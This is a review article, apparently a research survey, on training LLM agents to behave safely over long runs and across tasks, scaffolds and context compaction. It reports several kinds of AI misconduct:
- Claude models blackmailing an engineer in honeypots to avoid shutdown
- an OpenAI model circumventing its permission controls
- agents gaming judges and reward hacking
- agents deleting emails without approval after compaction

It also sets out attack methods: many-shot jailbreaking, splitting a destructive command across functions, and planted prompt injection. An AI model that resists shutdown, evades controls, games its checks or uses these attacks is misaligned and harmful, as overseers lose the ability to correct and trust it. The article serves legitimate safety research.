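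Fixed rules are easy to apply, and an agent can't get around them with a persuasive argument. But the trainer has to know the category of every request beforehand, and each category describes only a single request. If a user split a harmful job into benign-looking requests, the agent would earn full reward for carrying out each one promptly. Asking for confirmation protects an honest user from the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't stop a malicious user, who will confirm the harmful action.

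### Rewards at single steps

If blame for a whole run is too blunt, training can instead reward steps as they happen. The best evidence on this comes from general agent training. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text adventure games with rewards at different intervals. They used PPO, which relies on a critic to predict future reward, and RLOO, which compares each run with the average of the others.

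| Average steps per reward | PPO: tasks completed (%) | RLOO: tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 41 | 35 |
| 2.9 | 29 | 55 |
| 1.2 | 58 | 55 |

The untrained model completed 29%, so the middle setting gave RLOO its full benefit and PPO none. A safety trainer can't assume a step reward that works with one algorithm will work with another. GRPO, which most of the safety methods use, did poorly on the longer games. It raised a 7B model's success rate from 28% to 36%, while PPO reached 72%.

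The source of the reward mattered as well. On software repair tasks, the untrained model succeeded 4% of the time. Training with a reward only for passing all the tests left success at 4.2%, while a reward for the share of tests passed raised it to 22%. Rewards from two language models that wrote their own tests to score the work raised success only to 7.2% and 9.3%. Safety training often has no equivalent of a real test suite and must rely on a judge model.

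Training on the outcome alone carries a particular risk for safety. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that during GRPO training on a coding task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the quality of single actions fell by 0.097. Much of what the model learned was how to recover from errors. Placed in the same situation as the untrained model, it chose the better action only 46.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% after a deliberately inserted mistake.

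That skill is useful when code fails a test and the agent can rewrite it, but an agent can't recover a deleted folder that had no backup. None of these tasks measured safety, so extending the results to irreversible actions is an inference, which Zhu and colleagues also make. They found that exact step rewards largely removed the weakness in a simple grid game, where the value of every move can be calculated. On BFCL, which has no exact step scores, GiGPO and PPO did no better than GRPO when the agent had few turns.

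### Harm that lies in the sequence

Some violations happen at one identifiable step. *SafeBranch* (2026), which studies agents that plan physical tasks, describes an agent that puts a peach on a soiled plate. The agent completes the task, but that single choice makes the run unsafe. The method trains on pairs of actions at such a step, one safe and one unsafe, both of which continue the task. The agent therefore learns a safe way to continue instead of just learning to refuse.

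Other violations have no such step. Dai and colleagues' attack splits a destructive command between two functions. A judge that sees only the current call finds nothing wrong with writing either function or with running them together. If it sees the whole history, it can recognise the last call as harmful, but it still has to decide whether to assign any blame to writing the second function, since an honest programmer might have written the same code.

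Harm that builds up gradually is even harder to judge. Suppose an agent sends a client's file to an outside address in twenty short extracts, and a judge flags any step whose risk it rates above 0.5. If it rates each extract 0.1, it flags none of them, even though the agent has sent the whole file. Judging the complete run would catch the leak, but too late to stop it. *StepSafe* (2026) trains a separate monitor to intervene during the run. The monitor reads the run so far and chooses at each step whether to let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. Its training data has to mark when intervention becomes justified, and a label on the finished run does not include that information.

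### How agents can exploit each kind of judge

MOSAIC's judge reads the agent's plans and safety checks as well as its actions. Agarwal and colleagues found that this helped training converge, but it also lets the agent earn reward for what it writes rather than what it does. A run with a reckless deletion might win its comparisons because the agent wrote a reassuring safety check first. A second judge that sees only the tool calls and their results would reveal this if the two judges' rankings began to diverge.

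An agent can follow the letter of a rule while still attempting what the rule was meant to prevent. Sha and colleagues at first rewarded the agent for producing no tool-call tag in response to a malicious request, but found that it could still try to call the tool without the tag, so they added the refusal classifier.

An agent can collect step rewards by adding unnecessary steps. If each safe step earns 0.1 and a violation subtracts 1, ten needless directory listings offset one forbidden deletion. Keeping only the penalties prevents this, but penalties can discourage useful attempts. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) cites an earlier study in which penalising failed code execution made an agent perform worse. An agent can also move the harm to where the judge doesn't check, for instance by writing a command into a script that a later, harmless-looking step runs.

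Measuring a step's consequences is harder to fool than judging how the step looks. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picks out a segment of a run, restarts the agent several times from just before it and just after it, and compares how often the two sets of continuations succeed. The method gives extra credit to helpful decisions, but a safety trainer could use the same procedure to find harmful ones. If the agent ran a destructive command in one of eight continuations from just before it wrote the second function, and in six of eight from just after, then writing that function raised the risk by 62.5 percentage points, however harmless it looked.

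This takes 16 extra runs for one segment, and with so few, a difference of 30 points could easily be due to chance. It also requires a sandbox that can restore every file and account to an earlier state, and a reliable way to recognise the harm at the end. GiGPO needs no extra runs, because it compares actions only where existing runs pass through the same state. But *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that GiGPO's estimates become unreliable when few runs share a state, which is likely to be usual in long agent tasks because every file edit changes the state.

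## How far safety training carries over from chat to tools and from known to new tasks

Training on agent runs requires sandboxes, working tools and judges that can follow long transcripts. Developers could avoid much of that expense if the restraint a model learns in chat carried over to tool use, but early evidence suggested it does not carry over by itself.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training, where a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They took a misaligned model, whose behaviour had turned harmful, and applied the standard remedy for chat, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the replies that people prefer. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks, according to *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum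 and Young, 2026). A developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the remedy had worked. Because the model was already misaligned before RLHF, the result is better evidence about repairing misaligned models than about ordinary safety training.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think the problem is general. Developers who train a model in chat and deploy it as an agent assume that its good behaviour will survive a change of scaffold (the software that connects the model to tools, memory and incoming information) and will extend to situations that weren't in its training.

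They doubt the first assumption in particular, because a scaffold changes what the model reads, what it can do, how long it interacts and how it reasons. In their example, a model reads in a test question that a new version will replace it tomorrow, and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would instead learn of the replacement from a cheerful email about an upgrade, among unrelated emails about lunch plans and fire safety, and nobody would point out that it had a moral choice to make.

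Chat models and agents also produce different outputs. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes unsafe advice, forbidden tool calls that the system blocks, and forbidden tool calls that take effect. A chat test can detect only the first. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and that nobody knows how large the gap between chat and agent behaviour usually is.

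They also warn that training inside one scaffold may not protect a model inside another. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ClawSafety* by planting malicious instructions in the files, emails and web pages that agents read during office work. In the OpenClaw scaffold, attack success ranged from 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% against GPT-5.1. Attack success against Sonnet in two other scaffolds was 45.8% and 48.6%. The percentages for those two scaffolds are consistent with 24 cases per type of attack, compared with 40 in OpenClaw, so a gap of under nine points could easily be chance. Feng and colleagues found a 17-point spread across scaffolds on 2,653 tasks, which is stronger evidence.

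Wei and colleagues conclude that models which refuse harmful requests in chat comply as agents, but their main results don't include a chat test of the same models. Their benchmark also tests planted instructions, which are a different threat from a harmful user. The benchmark shows that these agents are vulnerable, but it can't measure how much less safe the models are with tools than in chat.

### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

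Some chat training carries over. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of these models' safety training was chat without tools.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the behaviour came mainly from a gap in the safety training, not from some other part of training that had taught it. In an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including stories in which an AI turns on people. In one test it misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the trained character had not carried over.

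Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and three honeypots, which are test scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave, here by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

The team tried training on similar dilemmas. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant with a strong goal finds an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not act unethically and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. Although every example showed the right choice in a situation much like the test, misconduct fell only to 15%.

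Next, they produced the replies using a prompt with added instructions, such as to be transparent, to respect established rules and to leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training the model on the replies. With the best version of the instructions, misconduct fell to about 3%.

Two published excerpts show the difference. In the first, written without the extra instructions, an assistant that assesses boat repairs considers its urgent job and a rival system's poor record, then rules out sabotage in a sentence or two. In the second, an assistant threatened with replacement works out that changing performance data would be falsification, notes that it is being judged by an unfair measure, and decides to say so through proper channels. Both assistants behave well, but only the second gives reasons that would apply in a different case.

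The third approach moved the dilemma from the AI to the user. In the "difficult advice" data, a user asks Claude what to do when they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In one example, a conversation without tools, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a new limit. It asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, suggests ways to speed up approvals and says that the decision belongs with the people responsible for the grid.

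| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Misconduct on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI dilemmas, filtered for good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| AI dilemmas, replies that give reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | Not stated | 19% |

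Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas. The advice-trained model also had the lowest overall misbehaviour score on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many more kinds of misconduct, beating the original Sonnet 4 and both dilemma-trained models in the comparison. The detailed results imply that the advice data reduced misconduct to about 1%, although the study's introduction says zero.

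The last row of the table shows that the chat format explains little of the improvement. To make the advice data, Claude drafted a user's question and revised it, then wrote a reply under instructions drawn from its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. A second pass compared the reply with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Skipping the question's revision raised misconduct to only 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Skipping the reply's rewrite raised it to 19%, barely better than no training.

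Chat data may need better replies than agent data does. With dilemma training, extra instructions alone were enough to bring the rate down to 3%, but training on advice written under similar instructions had almost no effect until the advice was rewritten. The datasets also differed in size, so this comparison is only suggestive. It fits the November 2025 result, in which ordinary chat training did not carry over to agent tasks.

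The advice data is also closer to the test than it first appears. To generate it, the team told Claude they were worried about a model's willingness to take extreme action for its own interests, and asked for principles relevant to that problem. The data differed from the honeypots in format and in who faced the dilemma, but it involved largely the same principle. The broader audit is therefore better evidence of transfer than the fall from 22% to 1%.

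### Whether the reasons did the work

Kutasov and colleagues believe that explaining good conduct works better than demonstrating it. But their replies that gave reasons may also have been clearer, more careful or different in style, and the team did not test replies with equally thoughtful but irrelevant reasoning.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a small version of that test. They wanted Qwen3-4B to put its final answers in a box whatever the question. They trained it to do this on maths questions, then asked it about other things, such as gifts or technical instructions.

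| Training examples | Other answers boxed (%) |
|---|---|
| Boxed maths answers only | 10.3 |
| The same, with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its answers | 94.5 |
| The same, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4 |
| Boxed answers with a neutral sentence that never mentions boxes | 62.5 |

The third row may help explain why bare demonstrations did so little for Sonnet 4. Fine-tuning spreads its effect over every word of a reply. The dilemma transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, and the decision to refuse might take up one sentence. In the boxing experiment, the model learned the habit from the stated policy even when training ignored the act. Likewise, a page of reasoning about honesty could teach the model more than the sentence in which it declines.

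The last row doesn't fit that account well. A filler sentence produced more than half of the gain, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for it. Other filler sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. Giving the reason still worked best, but some of the improvement in Anthropic's experiments might come from changing the form of the replies rather than their content.

A habit learned this way also has to last through later training. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of a smaller Claude model on documents about the constitution, some with added high-quality chat data, and then put them through reinforcement learning. These versions kept their advantage over one without that preparation. But they chose reinforcement learning tasks aimed at harmlessness, which should reinforce good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent what happened in Shen's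 experiments, where reward favoured breaking a rule.

Even harmless later training can undo the effect of safety training. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers that followed a written philosophy meant to discourage self-interested misconduct. Further fine-tuning on ordinary material could erase the improvement while leaving the model's general ability intact. The improvement lasted better when training had mixed in ordinary answers by the same model from the start, or had begun with documents about the philosophy. Plaut, however, found that agents kept most of their safety gain through later training for helpfulness, so whether the gain lasts seems to depend on the method and material as well as the order of training.

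### Tools that the model never uses

Another Anthropic experiment changed the context of safety training without making the tasks agentic. The company's older reinforcement-learning tasks mostly consisted of a harmful request in chat, with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described a situation where the harmful request might seem acceptable. They left the user's message unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering it.

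Mixing these tasks with the plain ones made the honeypot scores improve faster, a gain Kutasov and colleagues describe as small but significant. One plausible explanation is that a model trained only on refusals without tools can treat tools as a sign that different rules apply. Adding unused tools to the refusal examples removes that cue. The experiment can't confirm this, because it changed the tools and the system prompts together.

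These results weaken the case for training directly on agent runs. Training on the runs closest to the test helped little until the replies contained better reasoning, and training on a much smaller set of chat advice then worked as well. Training near the test can also make the test results misleading. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in less familiar situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. Those models differ in other ways too, but the honeypot tests alone would have made Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was.

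Training on chat may also prepare a model better for scaffolds that its developer does not control. A company can train its model in one scaffold, but its customers will build many others. If the model learns a principle instead of a sequence of tool calls, what it learns depends less on the tools.

But the honeypots test only some of what agents need to learn. In the blackmail scenario, the untrained model wrote that using the engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, then gave its goal priority. Better reasoning can correct that decision. It is less likely to help an agent that has written two innocent-looking functions without realising that together they delete a directory, and it may not help an agent remember that an approval has lapsed. Those agents need practice in reading the state of a task, which a conversation about ethics does not provide.

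The honeypots also present a recognisable ethical choice and don't test whether a model can keep track of limits through a very long run. One company ran all of the experiments, mostly on its own mid-sized and small models, and judged the models with its own tests.

### Why safe behaviour may be harder to carry to a new task

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that the right way to do a task safely changes more sharply between tasks than the right way to do it without regard for safety. If so, an agent that has mastered both on familiar tasks will still find it harder to do new tasks safely than just to do them.

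A small change in a task can require a large change in safe behaviour. Suppose a drone has to fly to a target. Moving the target by a metre usually changes the direct route only slightly, but if the new direct route would cross a forbidden area, the safe route may have to go around the other side.

The Lipschitz constant measures how sharp such changes can be. Let $\theta$ describe a task and $f(\theta)$ the right behaviour for it. The constant is the largest possible change in behaviour per unit of change in the task:

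$$L = \sup_{\theta_1 \ne \theta_2} \frac{\lVert f(\theta_1) - f(\theta_2)\rVert}{\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2\rVert}.$$

If an agent handles a new task exactly as it would handle the most similar training task, and the two tasks are 0.1 apart, its behaviour can be wrong by up to $0.1L$. Here $L$ is the most the right behaviour can change per unit of distance between tasks. The error can reach 0.2 when $L = 2$ and 2 when $L = 20$. Reducing the second error to 0.2 would require training tasks ten times closer together, which means about a thousand times as many if tasks vary along three dimensions. A real model does not simply copy the nearest example, but its training examples also help it less when the right behaviour changes quickly between tasks.

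Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple class of control systems. They compare the best controller for normal conditions with the best controller for the worst disturbances it might meet. Under certain conditions, the Lipschitz constant for the second, safe controller is at least $c$ times the constant for the first, and for some systems $c$ can be arbitrarily large.

The proof gives only limited support to claims about language-model agents. Let $a$ be the largest share of the system's state that can carry over from one step to the next. By the theorem's formula, $c$ cannot exceed $1/(2a)$, so the guarantee is strong only when very little of the state carries over. At $a = 0.01$ the limit is 50, but at $a = 0.25$ it is 2. When an agent edits files, nearly all of the state carries over, because a deleted file stays deleted. The value of $c$ can also fall below 1, and then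 the theorem does not guarantee that safety is harder. In simulations, the safe controller consistently had the larger constant, even where the theorem's conditions did not hold.

### The customer-records experiment

Slutzky and colleagues then tested the idea on a simulated drone and on a language-model agent that creates and updates customer records through a browser. In each case, they trained a student model to imitate either a teacher that followed safety rules or one that ignored them.

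For the customer records, GPT-5.2 was the teacher and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was the student. The safe teacher's written rules required it to warn the user before saving personal data such as a phone number, creating a contact with no phone or email, or entering a suspicious value such as a due date earlier than the start date. The researchers gave each value that could be invalid a 40% chance of being wrong.

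The experiment used 30 types of task, such as creating an account with a name, phone number and state. The student trained on 24 types, using seven runs of each, and faced the other six only in the test. It never saw the written rules and had to infer them from the teacher's actions. The team repeated the experiment eight times.

The table shows how much the students' actions differed from their teachers'. For the customer records, the error is the percentage of actions that did not match exactly. The drone errors are on a different scale, so they can be compared only with each other.

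| Student and teacher | Error on known tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, teacher ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Drone, teacher avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Drone, teacher prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records, teacher ignores safety | 15.77% | 16.93% |
| Customer records, teacher follows safety rules | 16.48% | 25.94% |

As the theory predicts, the students of the safe and unsafe teachers did about equally well on familiar customer-record tasks, but on new tasks the error rose by 1.2 percentage points for the unsafe teacher's student and by 9.5 for the safe teacher's student.

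The size of the gap is harder to interpret because these errors are mismatches with the teacher's actions, not safety violations. The student's action had to match the teacher's character for character. Most of the safe teacher's extra actions were presumably warnings, which are free text. If the student warned about the right problem in different words, that counted as an error.

This could account for much of the 9-percentage-point gap between the two students on new tasks. Over 270 runs, the safe teacher took 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's actions were extra steps. The student matched the safe teacher well on known tasks, so it could reproduce the warnings there, but a new type of record might call for new wording. The simulated browser already has a program that checks each rule, and violation rates from that program would show whether the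 student forgot the warnings or worded them differently.

Hiding the rules also made the test harder than much real agent work. For example, one rule requires a warning for any deal worth more than $5,000. A model couldn't work out that limit through good judgment, and could learn it from examples only by seeing deals above and below it. An employer would normally state the limit in the instructions.

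### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Slutzky and colleagues list their reliance on imitation as a limitation, but part of their argument does not depend on it. If safe behaviour changes sharply with the task, the difficulty comes from the tasks themselves, and reinforcement learning faces it too, because reward on 24 tasks gives an agent no direct information about what to do on the 25th.

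Reinforcement learning, however, does not require the agent to copy one teacher. Many ways of working may satisfy the same rules, and some vary much less from task to task. For example, an agent could warn the user before saving any record. It would then satisfy the rule on personal data even in unfamiliar tasks, without having to recognise which fields are personal. Imitation training would treat each unnecessary warning as an error, but reinforcement learning that penalises only violations could teach this simpler habit.

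An agent with this simple habit gives needless warnings, which users soon tire of and stop reading. A reward that also discourages over-warning would push the agent back towards making the finer distinctions that Slutzky and colleagues expect to be hard to transfer. Their argument therefore applies most strongly where an agent must be safe without being overcautious.

An agent can also use tools to check facts, such as how many requests remain or whether an approval has expired. The same habit of checking before acting can then apply to tasks that look quite different. In terms of the theory, the correct action may vary sharply with the task description but much less once the agent has the right information. Reinforcement learning can reward checking, but whether it does depends on the training tasks. Shen's penalty for violations carried over to some new tasks much better than to others.

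### Where the findings fit together

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the models had to learn. Claude already knew what blackmail was, and training had to make it act on that knowledge in an unfamiliar setting. The small Llama model had to learn a company's private rules from 168 runs and apply them to new kinds of records. Reasons can help with the first problem because the same reason covers many cases, but they can't supply a number the model hasn't learned.

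Dai and colleagues found that safety training on file-system tasks carried over to eight other tools and websites, which resembles the Claude result. Their method mainly taught models to recognise disguised versions of requests they would already refuse, so the models didn't need to learn a new judgment when the harm took a different form with each tool.

This suggests that training on chats with well-explained replies could teach general principles at low cost and for any scaffold. The agent's instructions could state the local rules, and training on agent runs could focus on teaching the model to find those rules, keep track of them and notice when they change.

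In one of Shen's results, the model trained with a penalty broke rules far more often when the warehouse workflow reappeared as a public-service task. A need to guess a private rule does not explain this failure, because there was no such rule. The theory of Slutzky and colleagues does not explain it either, because the correct behaviour was the same in both settings. Teaching a model the reasons for rules is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

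Nobody has tested whether it would. Slutzky and colleagues think that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough and call for fundamentally different methods. Kutasov and colleagues got broad improvement from a small dataset, but with a far more capable model and a different kind of test. The customer-records task would allow a direct comparison between a student that imitates only the teacher's actions, one that also learns the reason for each warning, and one that has the rules in its instructions. Repeating this with a larger model and counting actual violations on the six unseen tasks would show how much of the difficulty comes from safety itself and how much from the way the students learned it.

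## Training for runs longer than the training data

A model trained on the task, the tools and the rule may still break the rule because the run is longer than any in its training data. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a chat conversation grows. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. A single figure for all long conversations doesn't show whether reliability was still falling when they ended.

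Longer runs can lead to more violations in at least four ways. The model may follow an early rule less closely even though the rule is still in its context. Examples of bad behaviour may build up in the context. The software around the agent may replace the early part of the run with a summary that omits the rule. Or the agent's behaviour may not change, and a longer run gives it more chances to break a rule. These causes need different remedies, even though the operator sees the same violation each time.

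### Rules that fade while still in view

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models investigate a simulated server fault. Early on, each model read a file with eight rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. Later the user asked for a long report that tested all eight rules. In the main condition, the context also included descriptions of 20 extra tools.

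Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports requested at turn 5 and 33% of those requested at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Two other models showed a similar difference between the two rules, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. Formatting rules are easy for a program to check, but safety training doesn't cover bullet points, so compliance with a ban on revealing passwords might decline at a different rate.

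Gamage thinks the model gives less weight to a rule as more text follows it. The agent's own replies could also explain the difference between the two rules. Each reply with the incident number is another example of obeying that rule, but a reply without bullet points is a much weaker reminder of the ban, and a reply with them is an example of breaking it. However, the amount of text in the context predicted failures while the number of turns did not, which counts against this second explanation. A direct test would replace the agent's early violations with compliant replies and check whether later compliance recovers.

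Restating the rules restored compliance without retraining. Gamage suggests restating them before the "safe turn depth", the turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%. That was about turn 11 for Mistral Large 3 and turn 7 for Qwen 3.5. If the rule protected passwords, an operator would need to restate it much earlier, because half the replies would break it by that turn.

Refusals learned in training change unpredictably as the context gets longer. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to AgentHarm tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to about half its starting rate according to the main text. Grok was not more dangerous at that length, despite refusing less, because it could no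 longer complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also halved, so its extra refusals may reflect confusion as much as caution.

### Training a model to remember its instructions

The most direct claim that training can help comes from OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running models. The company found that its models remembered instructions less well on long rollouts, and that training this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. The account doesn't describe the training method or give any numbers, so a reader can't tell how long the runs were or how much the model improved. It also reports no ablation, a comparison with the same model trained without this component.

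The work followed limited internal use in which a model built for long tasks acted outside its permissions, at least once while stating that it meant to get around a control. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it, and gave users more control. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. Because OpenAI introduced the memory training alongside these other changes, nobody outside the company can tell how much the training contributed.

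Better memory also can't prevent violations the model commits knowingly. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that better memory for instructions will reduce incidents, but he treats a model that will get around its restrictions whenever that completes the task as a separate problem. Shen's agent with the request allowance had this second problem.

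### Bad examples that build up

The best-known result on length and safety training comes from chat. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses one long prompt. The prompt contains many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and it ends with the attacker's real question. With enough examples, the model continues the pattern and answers that question too.

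The attack's strength followed a power law. Let $L(n)$ be the negative log-probability of the harmful answer after $n$ examples, so that a lower value means a more likely answer. In simplified form,

$$L(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line. $C$ sets its height and $\alpha$ its slope. Fine-tuning raised the line but left the slope about the same.

Suppose the attack starts to work when $L$ falls to 1, and the untrained model has $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The attacker then needs 64 examples, because $8/\sqrt{64} = 1$. If fine-tuning doubles $C$ to 16, the attacker needs 256. A developer who tested with 100 examples would see the defence hold, but it would fail against an attacker who could fit 256 in the context. Halving $\alpha$ to 0.25 instead, with $C$ still at 8, would raise the number to 4,096, and an $\alpha$ of zero would stop the attack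 at any length. The 2024 paper reports that even training on examples of the attack did not prevent harm once the context was long enough.

Later work did change the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, some of them attacks that ended with a proper reply and others ordinary conversations of up to 40 exchanges. They tested the model on four sets of questions, two of them from sources absent from training. On three of the four, adding more examples to the prompt no longer made the harmful answer more likely. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before fine-tuning.

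This is weaker evidence about length than it seems, because the attacks in training contained up to 49 harmful answers or 65 insults and the tests stopped at 48 examples. The curve was flat only over lengths the model had trained on. On the fourth set, the curve still sloped towards failure, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would begin to work at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They treat this as four times the model's context window, but Meta built Llama 3.1 with a window of 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could attempt a prompt of that length.

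An agent's own actions can become bad examples in its context. If it skips an approval at steps 10, 15 and 20, its context at step 25 contains three examples of proceeding without approval. Neither many-shot study tests whether a model copies its own past actions as readily as it copies invented dialogue. It would be easy to try the same remedy, though, by starting training from runs that already contain violations and rewarding the agent for asking for approval at step 25.

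### Rules that summaries leave out

A model's context window limits how much text it can read at once. When a run nears that limit, the software usually uses compaction, in which a model summarises the run so far and the agent continues from the summary.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a neutral message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

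Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found almost the same split across a wider range of rules. Seven models never broke a rule when they could read it in full, but broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. The five models whose summaries were checked by a judge broke the rule in 38% of cases where the summary omitted it and in none where the summary kept it. When Chen never stated a rule, the seven models took the action it would have forbidden 47% of the time, so agents that had lost a rule behaved much like agents that never had it.

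The agent's own safety training makes only a limited difference when the agent continues from a summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summary and in 53% when the summary came from DeepSeek's model. To check that the missing rule was the cause, Chen put it back into a summary that lacked it, and GLM-5.1's violation rate fell from 60% to zero. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule in an unsummarised context, but that context was only 5,900 tokens, which is short for an agent, so the result is little evidence about whether a rule's influence fades in longer contexts.

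Training protects some behaviour when an agent's context is summarised. Compaction raised violations by 6 percentage points for general safety norms, such as not reading private keys, and by 50 points for rules particular to one organisation, such as a spending limit. The model's weights hold the general norms, so a summary cannot remove them. If a developer trains general principles and leaves local rules to the instructions, compaction puts the local rules at risk.

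Estimates of how often summaries lose a rule vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of constraints survived, but most of their tests placed one constraint in about 100,000 tokens of mostly unrelated material, and most of the models writing the summaries were small or open-weight. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of what users had asked for. The summaries dropped 6% of the features users wanted built, but 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a feature request from its files, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation.

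The losses compound because each summary draws on the one before. On a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found that the first summary dropped about one rule on average and the tenth dropped about two, even though the prompt asked the models to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped nearly all three. For the two models with the largest context windows, the frequency of compaction barely affected task scores, so a developer who watched only those scores could miss the lost rules.

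Rules missing from the summaries don't explain all the cheating, because in Salle and colleagues' runs it began before the first summary. Cheating may also cause the omissions, since an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in its summary.

Software can prevent much of this without any training. Chen's constraint pinning method stores the exact wording of each rule outside the history and inserts it again after every summary. This reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues used a separate extractor to collect constraints during the run, which kept over 90% of them. When they only told the summariser to attend to constraints, it kept fewer than 40% in long chats.

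In the inbox test, restating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. Wang and colleagues print one summary that describes the job as deleting promotional emails, when the user had asked for suggestions. A restated rule then conflicts with the summary's account of the task, so the software should check the summary's description of the goal as well as its list of rules.

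### Rewarding summaries that keep the rules

If the agent writes its own summaries, reinforcement learning can improve them. *CompactionRL* (2026) includes this summarizing, called compaction, in training. When the context is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from it and a few recent turns. Training covers the summary as well as the model's other actions. *RECAP* (2026) points out that a reward for the finished task is a noisy measure of any one summary's quality, because many later actions also affect the result.

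Both methods focus on completing tasks. If breaking a rule raises the score, rewarding only success could teach the agent to leave that rule out of its summaries. Suppose compliant work scores 0.70 and a violation scores 0.95. The agent breaks the rule in 38% of runs when its summary omits the rule, and never when the summary includes it. Omitting the rule then raises the average score by 0.38 × 0.25 = 0.095, so training favours summaries that omit it.

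Shen's penalty would reverse this. If each run with a violation loses 1 point, omitting the rule loses 0.38 × 0.75 = 0.285 points on average. The penalty still applies when the rule is no longer in the agent's context, because the software that checks the run still has it. Shen's experiments did not include compaction, so whether agents would learn to write better summaries this way is untested.

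### More chances to cross a limit

Small risks at each step add up over a long run, and a more persistent agent also creates new risks. OpenAI says its earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, while the long-running model often kept trying. Training an agent to persist therefore removes a stopping point that had kept some older models safe.

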